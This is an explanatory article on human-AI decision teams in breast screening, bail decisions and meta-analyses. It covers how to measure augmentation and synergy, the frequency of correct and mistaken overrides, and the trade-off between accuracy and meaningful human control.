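# Human-AI teams for decision making: better decisions under meaningful human control

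## What a human-AI decision team is, and its two aims

A human-AI decision team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that contribute to the same decision, such as a diagnosis, a ruling on a benefits claim or a verdict on another AI's output. In breast cancer screening, a well-studied case, a radiologist looks at a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. An AI system trained on earlier mammograms scores the same image for signs of cancer.

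Such programs now outperform a single radiologist on part of this task. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the human reader.

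Hospitals have combined radiologists and software in different ways. In Sweden's MASAI trial, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, software sent most scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists decision support. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result, and any scan the software scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. For an interim analysis of MASAI covering 80,033 women, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard double reading. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

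People who set up such a team usually want it to make better decisions than the radiologist would alone. They also want the radiologist to stay in control of the decision, which means at least that she can reject the program's score and answer for the result.

The two aims conflict when the radiologist and the program disagree. The program can improve the decision only if she changes her mind, but to have control she must be able to keep her own view. On the British figures, a radiologist who copied the program on every scan would catch about 104 more of every 1,000 cancers than the first readers did, and would wrongly flag about nine more of every 1,000 women without cancer, but she would have no control over the decision. If she ignored the program, she would keep full control, but her decisions would not improve. The aims can also support each other, since a radiologist who knows where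 the program tends to go wrong can better judge when to follow it and when to reject it.

### Basic terms

An AI system can be used at several stages of a decision. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists four, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished in 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In screening, these are roughly taking the images, marking suspicious areas, deciding whether to recall the patient and sending the letter. A program that only marks areas leaves the recall decision to the radiologist, although the marks may well influence where she looks.

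A person is *in the loop* when she approves each decision, and *on the loop* when she watches and can step in. Levels five and six of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, published in 1978, illustrate the difference. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level six, she has a limited time to veto before the computer acts by itself, so the action goes ahead if she is distracted. *Human oversight* is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. An *override* is a person's decision against the AI's recommendation.

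*Augmentation* means that the team decides better than the person alone. *Synergy*, sometimes called complementarity, means that it decides better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose a radiologist working with the Google system had found 50% of the cancers in the British sample, with no change in false alarms. That would be augmentation but not synergy, because she found 43.7% alone and the system found 54.1% alone.

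*Reliance* is how far a person follows the AI's advice. It is appropriate when the person follows good advice and rejects bad advice. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one form of inappropriate reliance. *Meaningful human control* requires more than a person's presence or signature, but theorists disagree about what else it requires.

### How the research area formed

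In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, working on air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. They judged people better at perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgment, and machines faster and better at repetition and calculation. Designers could then give each task to whichever did it better, but such a list becomes outdated as machines improve.

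In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist and computing pioneer Licklider (1960) proposed a closer partnership between people and computers. He had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over this work while people set the goals, formulated the hypotheses, chose the criteria, judged the results and handled very improbable situations. Computers would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status". Mammography software has since reversed those roles in diagnosis. This might not have surprised Licklider, who expected machines to outdo the brain in most of its functions eventually and described symbiosis as an interim that might last ten years or five hundred.

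Licklider also noticed a worse arrangement, in which engineers tried to automate a system fully, fell short, and left the operators to do whatever the machine could not. Decades of research have shown that people are badly suited to supervising automation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) collects the findings. Operators often misunderstand what the automation is doing. While it works, they get bored and attend to other things, and then a sudden burst of work overloads them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted this among the ironies of automation in 1983. Operators also notice faults later than people who do the task by hand. When the system's recommendation is wrong, they are more likely to make the same error, and their own skills fade with disuse.

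The US Air Force Research Laboratory had asked for that report, and the committee that wrote it shifted the focus from supervision to teamwork. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) described the same shift among researchers. The committee held that the person should in general have authority over the AI, for ethical and practical reasons. It also doubted that a team would outperform its members unless the people could understand and predict the AI's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and exert control over it in time. Because the committee treated control as a condition of good performance, the two aims overlap a good deal in its view.

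Part of the committee's case rests on the assumption that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future", which is much weaker in 2026 than it was in 2021. The findings that supervisors get bored, react late and lose their skills do not depend on that assumption and, if anything, matter more when the machine seldom fails.

### The framework of Gonzalez and colleagues

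The most developed recent account of such teams is *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026). Cleotilde Gonzalez, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had served on the National Academies committee. The paper's framework treats a team as something that thinks collectively and sorts its work into three functions.

Reasoning covers weighing evidence, options and values. Gonzalez and colleagues want the AI to act as a critic that exposes hidden assumptions, points out conflicts between goals and generates alternatives. Memory covers what the team knows and who in it knows what. The AI can store and retrieve past cases on a scale no person can match, while people check the sources and add practical knowledge that nobody wrote down. Attention covers what the team watches. The AI scans everything without tiring, and people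 take the ambiguous or novel cases. People govern all three functions by setting who may make which decisions and the rules for escalating a case.

A human-AI decision team deliberately gives people more authority than the AI. For ethics and accountability, the scheme by Gonzalez and colleagues has people set the goals and constraints and "sign off on consequential decisions", while the AI keeps auditable records and checks compliance with policy. In safety-critical or value-laden decisions, they limit the AI to advising, with little agency of its own. In their lending example, an AI system scores the risk, and human officers decide borderline applications and explain the outcome to applicants.

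The argument for requiring a human signature is that a person must be answerable for harm, because an AI system has no values of its own and nobody can hold it to account. This is a good reason to have a person at the end of the process, but it doesn't ensure that the person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. An officer who approves whatever the score suggests has still met the requirement to sign off. Gonzalez and colleagues recognize this gap and ask for interfaces that lead people to question the AI's output before accepting it.

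They also write that without complementary strengths, one could rely on the people alone or the AI alone. That holds if accuracy is the only aim. If control also matters, an organisation may have reason to keep a team that decides no better than its AI, and it must then decide how much accuracy to give up for control. The framework synthesises other people's findings, many of which, as Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge, come from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. Meta-analyses of such studies report mixed results on when teams succeed.

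### Tool or teammate

Not everyone accepts that an AI system can belong to a team. The strictest definition comes from a review of 76 experiments by the psychologist Tom O'Neill and colleagues, who wanted to stop researchers from using the word "team" for ordinary automation. In *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill explains that people and autonomous agents form a team only if they depend on each other in their work and its results, pursue a common goal, and are each "recognized as a unique team member occupying a distinct role". By this standard, screening software that radiologists regard as an instrument is not a team member, however much it alters their decisions, but the same software could qualify at another hospital if radiologists there saw it as a team member with its own role.

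The last requirement is hard to apply. O'Neill concedes that the studies did not always establish whether participants saw the agent as a team member, and that the research was done in laboratories, where student teams formed for the study did simulated tasks. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, add that "autonomy" is ambiguous because it can refer to the person, the machine or the relation between them.

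Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the teammate metaphor: "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". In a later remark quoted in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), he objects that the metaphor encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of exploiting what computers do differently. He is also concerned about responsibility, and prefers the terms "supertools" and "control centers", which, according to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), share the principle of clarity about who is responsible.

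Shneiderman also argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so more of one need not mean less of the other. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both, as in a surgical robot that lets the surgeon make finer incisions. He warns against repeating the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. His argument is useful but applies only partly to decisions, because a radiologist often cannot tell whether a risk score is right, and may not find out for months, whereas a surgeon can see where the blade goes.

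Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) object on other grounds in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* They argue that collaboration requires parties of similar status, each capable of intentional action and moral responsibility. A machine may have wide freedom in how it pursues its ends, but a human always chose those ends, and that person's interests may differ from those of the people who work with the machine. In the workplace, the employer usually owns the "co-worker". For example, when staff ran the Google screening system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the incoming data had shifted enough that its threshold, the score above which it flags a scan, needed resetting. Whoever sets that threshold influences every later case, and a radiologist who thinks of the software as a colleague with its own opinion may overlook that person's influence.

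Defenders of the word "team" reply that it never implied equality. Gonzalez and colleagues use "teaming" for a process of working together and state that it does not imply human-like agency. They think teaming makes clear lines of authority more necessary. The National Academies committee, replying directly to Shneiderman, defines a team as members who depend on one another in a common task. Its example is the search after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. Dogs and drones worked alongside people there, and nobody had to assume that a dog searches as a person does or has the same authority.

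Both camps put people in charge, but they disagree about how the word "team" affects those who hear it. The critics argue mainly from concepts and past design failures, which do not show that the label itself blurs responsibility. Berretta and colleagues count it as an advantage that employees may accept an AI more readily when they see it as a teammate. For decision making, that benefit is doubtful because people can also accept bad advice more readily.

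### What the label covers in practice

The word "team" causes a more concrete problem when researchers pool results. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, mapped 419 papers on human-AI teaming and AI-supported collaboration, then read 86 of them in full and recorded who worked with whom. In 27 papers the "team" was one person and one AI. In 23 it was several people working as peers around an AI. Others described workplace or clinical workflows, classrooms or oversight bodies, and in eight the arrangement remained unclear. Terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" did not distinguish the first two groups. Among the papers whose reported outcomes the coders could recover, 14 one-to-one studies and 20 peer-group studies used such terms.

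Two medical studies in the sample examine different things, so a review that averaged them would describe neither. In one, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support, which is evidence about how a doctor uses advice. In the other, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent, which is evidence about how clinicians coordinate.

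Shi and colleagues picked papers where they expected such confusion to matter, so their counts do not measure how common it is in the whole field. Sorting the papers also took a good deal of judgment. One pair of coders agreed on the type of arrangement in only 9 of the 16 papers they both coded, and another pair agreed in only 7 of 15. One lead coder then settled the disputed cases.

Their most consequential finding for decision teams is that only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Most of the others reported only that an AI was visibly present. This detail affects how much weight to give two radiologists' agreement. If both read the scan without the software's score, as in ScreenTrustCAD, a shared verdict reflects two separate judgments, but if both saw the score first, they may have followed it. In that case, their agreement doesn't show that the team was accurate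 or that the radiologists were in control.

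## Measuring whether the team decides better than its members

Testing whether a human-AI team decides better than its members requires three scores on comparable cases: the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Evaluators need the AI's score to establish synergy (the team outperforms both members), but not augmentation (the team outperforms the person alone). The cases are comparable if all three decide the same ones or if cases are assigned at random. Otherwise, the team could look better than its members because it got easier cases.

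Many studies find that human-AI teams outperform people without checking whether they also outperform the AI alone, as Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) note in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that in many experiments where advice helped, the AI was more accurate than the people, so participants could have improved by accepting all of its advice. Such a result doesn't show that the person contributed anything, and Steyvers and Kumar ask why a person should be involved if no ethical or legal reason requires it. The MASAI figures on breast screening also don't show whether people improved on the software's decisions, because they include no score for the software alone.

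### A worked example

Suppose a clinic makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions on scans and later learns the right answer to every one. The person and the AI first answer separately, with these results:

| Who is right | Scans |
|---|---|
| Both | 730 |
| Only the AI | 150 |
| Only the person | 70 |
| Neither | 50 |

The person gets 800 scans right alone, and the AI gets 880. They disagree on 220 scans, and because the question is yes-or-no, exactly one of them is right on each. If the team always keeps the answers they agree on, its score depends on how the person settles those 220.

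Let *a* be the share of AI answers she accepts when only the AI is right, and *b* the share she accepts when only she is right. Then:

Team score = 730 + 150*a* + 70(1 − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, the team scores 730 + 105 + 21 = 856. That is 56 more than the person alone and 24 fewer than the AI alone, so the team shows augmentation without synergy. The person accepted good and bad advice equally often, so she could not tell them apart. She improved only because the AI was right more often than she was. Whenever *a* equals *b*, the score is 800 + 80*a*, which is at most the AI's 880.

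If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, the team scores 885, a slight synergy. With perfect choice (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), it scores 950 and still gets 50 scans wrong.

The team beats the AI when 730 + 150*a* + 70(1 − *b*) is greater than 880, which simplifies to:

70(1 − *b*) > 150(1 − *a*)

The left side counts the person's correct overrides and the right side her mistaken ones, so the correct ones must outnumber the mistaken ones. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) proves the same condition for yes-or-no decisions in general. At 856 there were 21 correct overrides and 45 mistaken ones; at 885 there were 35 and 30.

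This condition is hard to meet when the AI is the better decider. In the clinic, only the AI is right on 150 scans and only the person is right on 70, so she must be more than twice as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The required ratio rises if the AI improves on the scans that only she now gets right. She must also override fewer than 140 times for the team to beat the AI. She can correct at most 70 AI errors, so if she overrides 140 times or more, at least half of her overrides are mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues derive a general version of this limit. They show that if an AI is right 90% of the time, a team that accepts less than 80% of its recommendations will always do worse than the AI.

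### Separating reliance from accuracy

Very different patterns of reliance can produce the same accuracy. The first three rows below all give a score of 856.

| *a* | *b* | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 21 | 45 | 856 |
| 0.84 | 1.00 | 0 | 24 | 856 |
| 0.37 | 0.00 | 70 | 94 | 856 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 35 | 30 | 885 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 70 | 0 | 950 |

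The person in the second row never catches an AI error that she would have avoided on her own. The person in the third row catches all 70 such errors, but also rejects 94 of the AI's correct answers. A clinic that cares about control should worry much more about the person in the second row, but it would not find her by looking at accuracy. She should question the AI more, while the person in the third row should trust it more.

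Schoeffer and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right 67.4% of the time. Participants accepted 85.9% of its recommendations and were right on 61.5% of cases. They overrode the AI correctly on 4.1% of cases and mistakenly on 10.0%. So although the acceptance rate alone would suggest that they relied on the AI too much, encouraging them to override it more often would probably have lowered their accuracy further unless they first got better at telling when it was wrong.

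A clinic can count correct and mistaken overrides from three records: the AI's recommendation, the final decision and the right answer. To calculate *a* and *b*, it also needs the answer the person gave before seeing the AI's. Hemmer and colleagues collected such answers in their experiments, but they acknowledge that committing to an answer first may change how people use the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues worry that people then stick to their first guess. The clinic can instead show the AI's advice on a random selection of cases. This doesn't disrupt the normal way of working, but it gives only averages, because nobody knows what the person would have decided without the advice on the cases where she had it. The clinic can also place known mistakes among real cases, called seeded errors, to estimate how often she accepts bad advice.

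Small samples can also show synergy by luck. In an example by Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right on seven of ten cases, and a person accepts seven of its answers at random and overrides the other three. She has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and she accepts 95 answers at random, her chance is about 31%. The clinic's score of 885 could also be luck. Of its 65 overrides, 35 were correct, and if each override had an even chance of being correct, 35 or more would be correct about three times in ten. The clinic would need many more scans before it could claim synergy.

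### Where a gain can come from

A team can beat its better member only if the other member can contribute something the better one misses. Hemmer and colleagues trace such contributions to differences in information and ability. A radiologist may have talked to the patient and read her records, while the AI has only the image. Even with identical information, the two may process it differently and so make different mistakes.

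Hemmer and colleagues also divide the room for improvement into two parts, which they call inherent and collaborative potential. In the clinic, the AI alone makes 120 errors. The person's own answers could correct 70 of them, and this is the inherent potential. On the other 50 scans, neither has the right answer, and only an exchange between them could produce it. This is the collaborative potential. Their example is a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. If each learned the reasons for the other's view, they might together reach the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour. This is harder with yes-or-no decisions, because both would have to abandon an answer they agreed on. Under the formula above, those 50 scans therefore stay wrong.

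Hemmer and colleagues used house prices to test the effect of giving people information that an AI lacks. The AI predicted the prices of 15 houses from their location, size and number of rooms, with an average error of $163,080. Of 101 participants, 53 saw the same data as the AI, and the other 48 also saw a photograph of each house.

| | Person alone | Team | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without photograph | $251,282 | $160,095 | $163,080 |
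| With photograph | $200,510 | $148,009 | $163,080 |

Only the participants with photographs beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. The photographs increased the inherent potential, and participants also used a larger share of it, 45% instead of 34%. Having private information did not make people pay less attention to the AI, though Hemmer and colleagues had thought it might.

In a test of unequal ability, 144 people classified 15 distorted images with the help of one of two AI models. One model was trained normally, and the other was trained to do well on images that people find hard. Each model was wrong on 26.7% of the images, and people working alone were wrong on about 30%. Teams with the normally trained model were wrong on 24.7%, and teams with the model trained on hard images were wrong on 14.6%.

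That is a large difference, but Hemmer and colleagues had selected the images so that the two models would be equally accurate. On the full test set, the complementary model had a higher error rate than the other model (33.75% against 26.66%). An organisation that wants the best team may therefore have to choose an AI that is worse by itself. This choice could also help with control, since people are better able to catch errors on cases they find easy. Both experiments used online participants and short, low-stakes tasks, so they show that these sources of gain exist but not how large they would be in a hospital.

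When a team fails to beat its AI, there may have been nothing to gain, because the AI was far more accurate or because both made the same mistakes. Or the person may have had something to add but relied on the AI at the wrong moments. Steyvers and Kumar suggest a way to tell these cases apart. The person and the AI answer independently, a statistical rule combines their answers, and the evaluator compares the result with what the person decides when she sees the AI's advice. If the statistical combination beats the AI and the real team does not, the problem is how she relies on the AI. If the combination doesn't beat the AI either, training her to use the advice better will probably achieve little. The clinic would do better to give her information that the AI lacks, or to decide whether she is there for accuracy or for control.

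### When outcomes are visible for only some decisions

The clinic in the example learns the right answer for every scan, but many organisations learn it for only some cases, and their own decisions determine which. If a judge demands bail from an arrested person, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved if released without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, developed a way to compare the judge alone, the judge with AI and the AI alone despite this problem. They applied it to their own randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit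 a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and nine factors from the person's criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond. In each case, the judge had a randomly assigned 50% chance of seeing the recommendation.

A decision counts as correct if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who would cause no trouble under it, or demands cash from someone who would. Researchers can see when a person given a signature bond misses court or commits a crime, but they can't see when cash bail was unnecessary, because they don't know how the person would have behaved under a signature bond. However, the cases the judge decides alone and those decided with the score differ only by chance, so both groups should contain the same proportion of people who would behave well. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases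 the judge alone gives signature bonds to 600 people who then behave well, and the judge with the score gives them to 620. The judge with the score must then have imposed 20 fewer unnecessary bails, whatever the true number of people who would behave well.

This works only if the score affects people's behaviour solely through the judge's decision, so they must not know whether the judge saw it. It also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not change the judge's decisions in later ones, which could be false if a judge gradually learned to apply the score's criteria. To make this assumption more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests, 1,891 in all.

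The trial never let the formula decide alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate its recommendation for every case. If the judge gave a signature bond when the formula recommended cash, the person's behaviour is on record, but if the judge demanded cash when the formula recommended a signature bond, how the person would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. These unknown outcomes made up 9.4% of cases in which the judge had no recommendation and 7.4% of cases in which the judge had one. The researchers therefore calculated a range for the difference between the formula and the judge, from the most favourable possibility to the least, and used both groups of cases to narrow it. The range is narrower when the formula and the judge agree more often.

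The judge disagreed with the formula in 30.1% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 24.5% after seeing it, so the recommendations changed some decisions. The judge's accuracy did not change significantly, so the trial found no augmentation. The formula alone would have imposed considerably more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, with no clear reduction in the other kind of error. Its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for new violent crime. The paper's introduction reports the same for missed court dates, but the detailed results are inconclusive on that comparison when both kinds of error count equally. The version Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* keeps the main conclusions.

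The AI-alone comparison shows that a judge who followed the formula more closely would probably have imposed more unnecessary bail. Without it, an evaluator might have assumed that the formula was the better decider and blamed the lack of improvement on a stubborn judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a rule for when to show the judge the recommendation, with new crime as the outcome. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with high scores on several risks, which reduced the error rate by just one percentage point.

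Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same comparison for Llama 3, an openly available language model, by giving it the inputs to the risk score and asking for a decision. Like the risk score, it was harsher and less accurate than the judge. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models of 2026, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model would do. The method still applies, because researchers can run any new model on the old cases without letting it affect real decisions. The findings on the risk score come from one county and from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method.

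### When errors differ in cost

Counting correct decisions treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for this by adding up the two kinds of error with a weight:

Total cost = wrongly lenient decisions + *w* × unnecessary bails

Here *w* is the harm of one unnecessary bail relative to one wrongly lenient decision. With new violent crime as the outcome, the data favoured the judge over the formula when *w* was 0.35 or more, that is, even if an unnecessary bail did only about a third as much harm as releasing someone who then committed a violent crime. With missed court dates as the outcome, *w* had to be at least 1.63. Below these values the data did not show which was better, and the formula was not clearly better at any value between 0.01 and 100.

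Weighting clinical errors by their harm can change whether a team is better than the AI alone. The team that scored 885 made 35 correct overrides and 30 mistaken ones. Suppose that each correct override spared a healthy patient a false alarm, that 25 of the mistaken ones caused a false alarm, and that the other five dismissed a cancer the AI had found. Compared with the AI alone, the team causes ten fewer false alarms but misses five more cancers. If a missed cancer is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, the team is worse than the AI, even though it makes more correct decisions.

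Someone has to choose the weight, because accuracy data alone can't determine it. This choice also gives people control over the team, since it determines which kinds of error the clinic tries hardest to avoid. Fixing the weight before seeing the results prevents the clinic from choosing one that suits its preferred conclusion.

The definition of a correct decision can be too simple. Some people would commit a crime whether or not they had to pay bail. In the study, requiring cash bail from them counts as correct, even though it doesn't prevent the crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that accounting for what would happen under both decisions requires stronger assumptions.

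### Fairness, and cases without an agreed answer

A team can have a good overall score and still get bad results for some of the people affected. Suppose 800 of the clinic's scans come from one group of patients and 200 from another, and the AI alone is right on 88% of the scans in each group, or 704 and 176 scans. A team that gets 717 and 168 right beats the AI overall, 885 to 880, but serves the smaller group worse than the AI would have. The clinic would notice only if it calculated all three scores for each group.

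The bail trial reported results by group. Seeing the formula's recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy for white or non-white people, or for men or women. But the formula alone would have imposed unnecessary bail on non-white people especially often, even though it did not use race as an input. A court would have missed this if it had considered only whether the formula helped the judge.

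Comparing groups also requires a definition of fairness. Fairness can mean that error rates are equal in every group, or that a given risk score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) ask those who deploy a team to state which definition they use and why it suits the decision.

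Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare decisions with. Court records can show whether someone missed a hearing, but not whether demanding bail was just. Ferrario and colleagues help only to a limited extent, by asking for evidence that the task is well defined and that its target and labels capture what the decision is really about, rather than a convenient substitute. If an organisation uses the majority view of an expert panel as the right answer, all three scores measure agreement with the panel. A reviewer who overrides the AI for a good reason that the panel overlooked will then count as wrong. Such scores may still help to find careless decisions, but they should not be called accuracy. Whoever picks the panel also has considerable power over what the team learns to regard as a good decision.

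### Is synergy the right goal?

Ferrario and colleagues argue that synergy should not be the standard for judging human-AI teams, partly because researchers lack a good theory of how it arises. They consider the frameworks of Hemmer and colleagues and of Gonzalez and colleagues too general to explain how a person and an AI combine their answers into a decision.

A more practical objection is that the clinic can calculate synergy only after it has made its decisions and learned the right answers. A radiologist looking at a new scan cannot tell from last year's score whether to follow the AI. That score may also be out of date, because the AI, the patients and the radiologist's habits can all change. The same is true of any accuracy measure, as Ferrario and colleagues recognise, but synergy is harder to keep up to date because it requires records of what the person, the AI and the team each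 decided.

Synergy also depends only on how the team compares with its members, so an incompetent person and a bad AI can achieve it by making slightly less bad decisions together. A team whose AI makes no mistakes can't achieve it, even though following that AI would be entirely reliable. The usual definition covers only whether the team did better, not by how much or what the improvement required. Pooled experiments show that synergy is uncommon in practice.

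Ferrario and colleagues therefore propose treating past synergy as one piece of evidence that a team is reliable. They draw on computational reliabilism, a philosophical theory that people are justified in accepting a computer's output if the process behind it usually gives adequate results. They apply this to the whole team, including its procedure for using the AI. A patient or regulator would then ask whether the team has a record of good decisions, whether its methods meet the standards of the field, and whether the organisation trains its staff, checks for errors and manages updates properly. A record of synergy strengthens the case that the team is reliable but is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish it.

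Ferrario and colleagues turn this into a reporting checklist that includes the cases the team is suitable for, how the person consults the AI, what happens when they disagree, the three scores with a breakdown by group, and what triggers a new evaluation. They also advise regulators against requiring synergy by law, because organisations would then optimise for a single yes-or-no measure and neglect the rest.

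For the cost of a team, they propose a formula:

Net gain = gain over the better member − *λ* × cost of the interaction

*λ* (lambda) is the improvement the organisation demands for each unit of cost. Suppose the person in the clinic spends two minutes on each of the 1,000 scans, about 33 hours, and the clinic demands one extra correct decision for every two hours of her time. The team must then make about 17 more correct decisions than the AI alone. The team that scored 885 gained five over the AI, so its net gain is about −12. With perfect choice it would gain 70, for a net gain of about 53. An organisation can take *λ* from an existing policy, from precedents such as the thresholds that health economists use, or from consultation with experts and the people affected. Ferrario and colleagues want it to publish the value and the reasons for it.

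The remedy clarifies what an organisation should report but gives no rule for weighing the different kinds of evidence. Ferrario and colleagues say the weights depend on the context, so two regulators could use the same checklist and reach different conclusions about the same team. The paper illustrates the approach with short scenarios but does not test whether the checklist improves judgments about which teams to trust.

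The net-gain formula also counts the person's time only as something spent to gain accuracy. If a clinic keeps her partly to maintain human control, those 33 hours serve a second purpose that the formula leaves out. A negative net gain is therefore not a sufficient reason to remove her, but it does measure how much the clinic gives up for her control, provided that she really exercises any.

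## Judging when a team is likely to help

A clinic can calculate its net gain only after its team has decided many cases. Until then, it has to predict the gain from how other teams have done. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). An effect size expresses one comparison, such as people with AI against people alone, as a single number. The three researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

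On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The typical team therefore showed augmentation but not synergy. If radiologists' accuracy had a standard deviation of five percentage points, a team with these average effects would be about 2.7 points more accurate than the radiologist alone and about 1.8 points less accurate than the better of the radiologist or the AI alone.

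The second average comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured how the AI performed alone. However, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same three researchers, found the same pattern. It covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, and hardly any of those experiments are in the new analysis.

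| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Team against person alone | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |
| AI explains its output | No significant difference | More augmentation |
| Person and AI do separate parts of the task | No significant difference | More augmentation and more synergy |

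In the older data, teams' performance relative to their better member improved from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 in those published in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of progress, but the 2026 average does not continue the trend.

### How far to trust the averages

AI agents carried out nearly all of the 2026 analysis. They began with database searches and the studies listed in twelve earlier reviews, then followed citations to and from every paper they accepted. The search produced 15,495 records. One agent screened titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another read the papers, accepted 420 and extracted the scores. The system repeats this cycle on a schedule, so the averages will change as new experiments appear.

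Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. They also had a model from a different company recheck 30 papers at each stage. Its results matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to accept or reject a paper, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the extracted data. Finding no such errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but the true error rate could still be almost one paper in ten, and both models could have made the same mistake.

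The analysis has other limits besides possible errors by the agents. It includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, and because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026. The averages mix gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality, which an organisation may value very differently. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, so the estimated gain of 0.53 may be too high. The loss against the better member shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 without the eight experiments whose results differed most from the rest, but it remains statistically significant.

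The biggest problem for anyone planning a team is how much the results vary. About 94% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. In the 2024 analysis, the team scored higher than its better member in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. Synergy is therefore far from rare, even though the average effect is negative, and a planner needs to know what the successful teams had in common.

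### Who is better alone

In the 2024 analysis, synergy depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54) but clearly better than the person (g = 0.74). An organisation that keeps a person in the decision to maintain human control should therefore expect to lose some accuracy when its AI decides better than the person.

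The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than their better member alone on decision tasks (g = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. Among decision tasks, teams did worst when the answer was a number (−0.81) or a choice between two options (−0.53). When there were several categories to choose from, the average effect was close to zero.

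Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative ability with two tasks from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake in one task and identified birds in photographs in the other. The AI was equally accurate in both.

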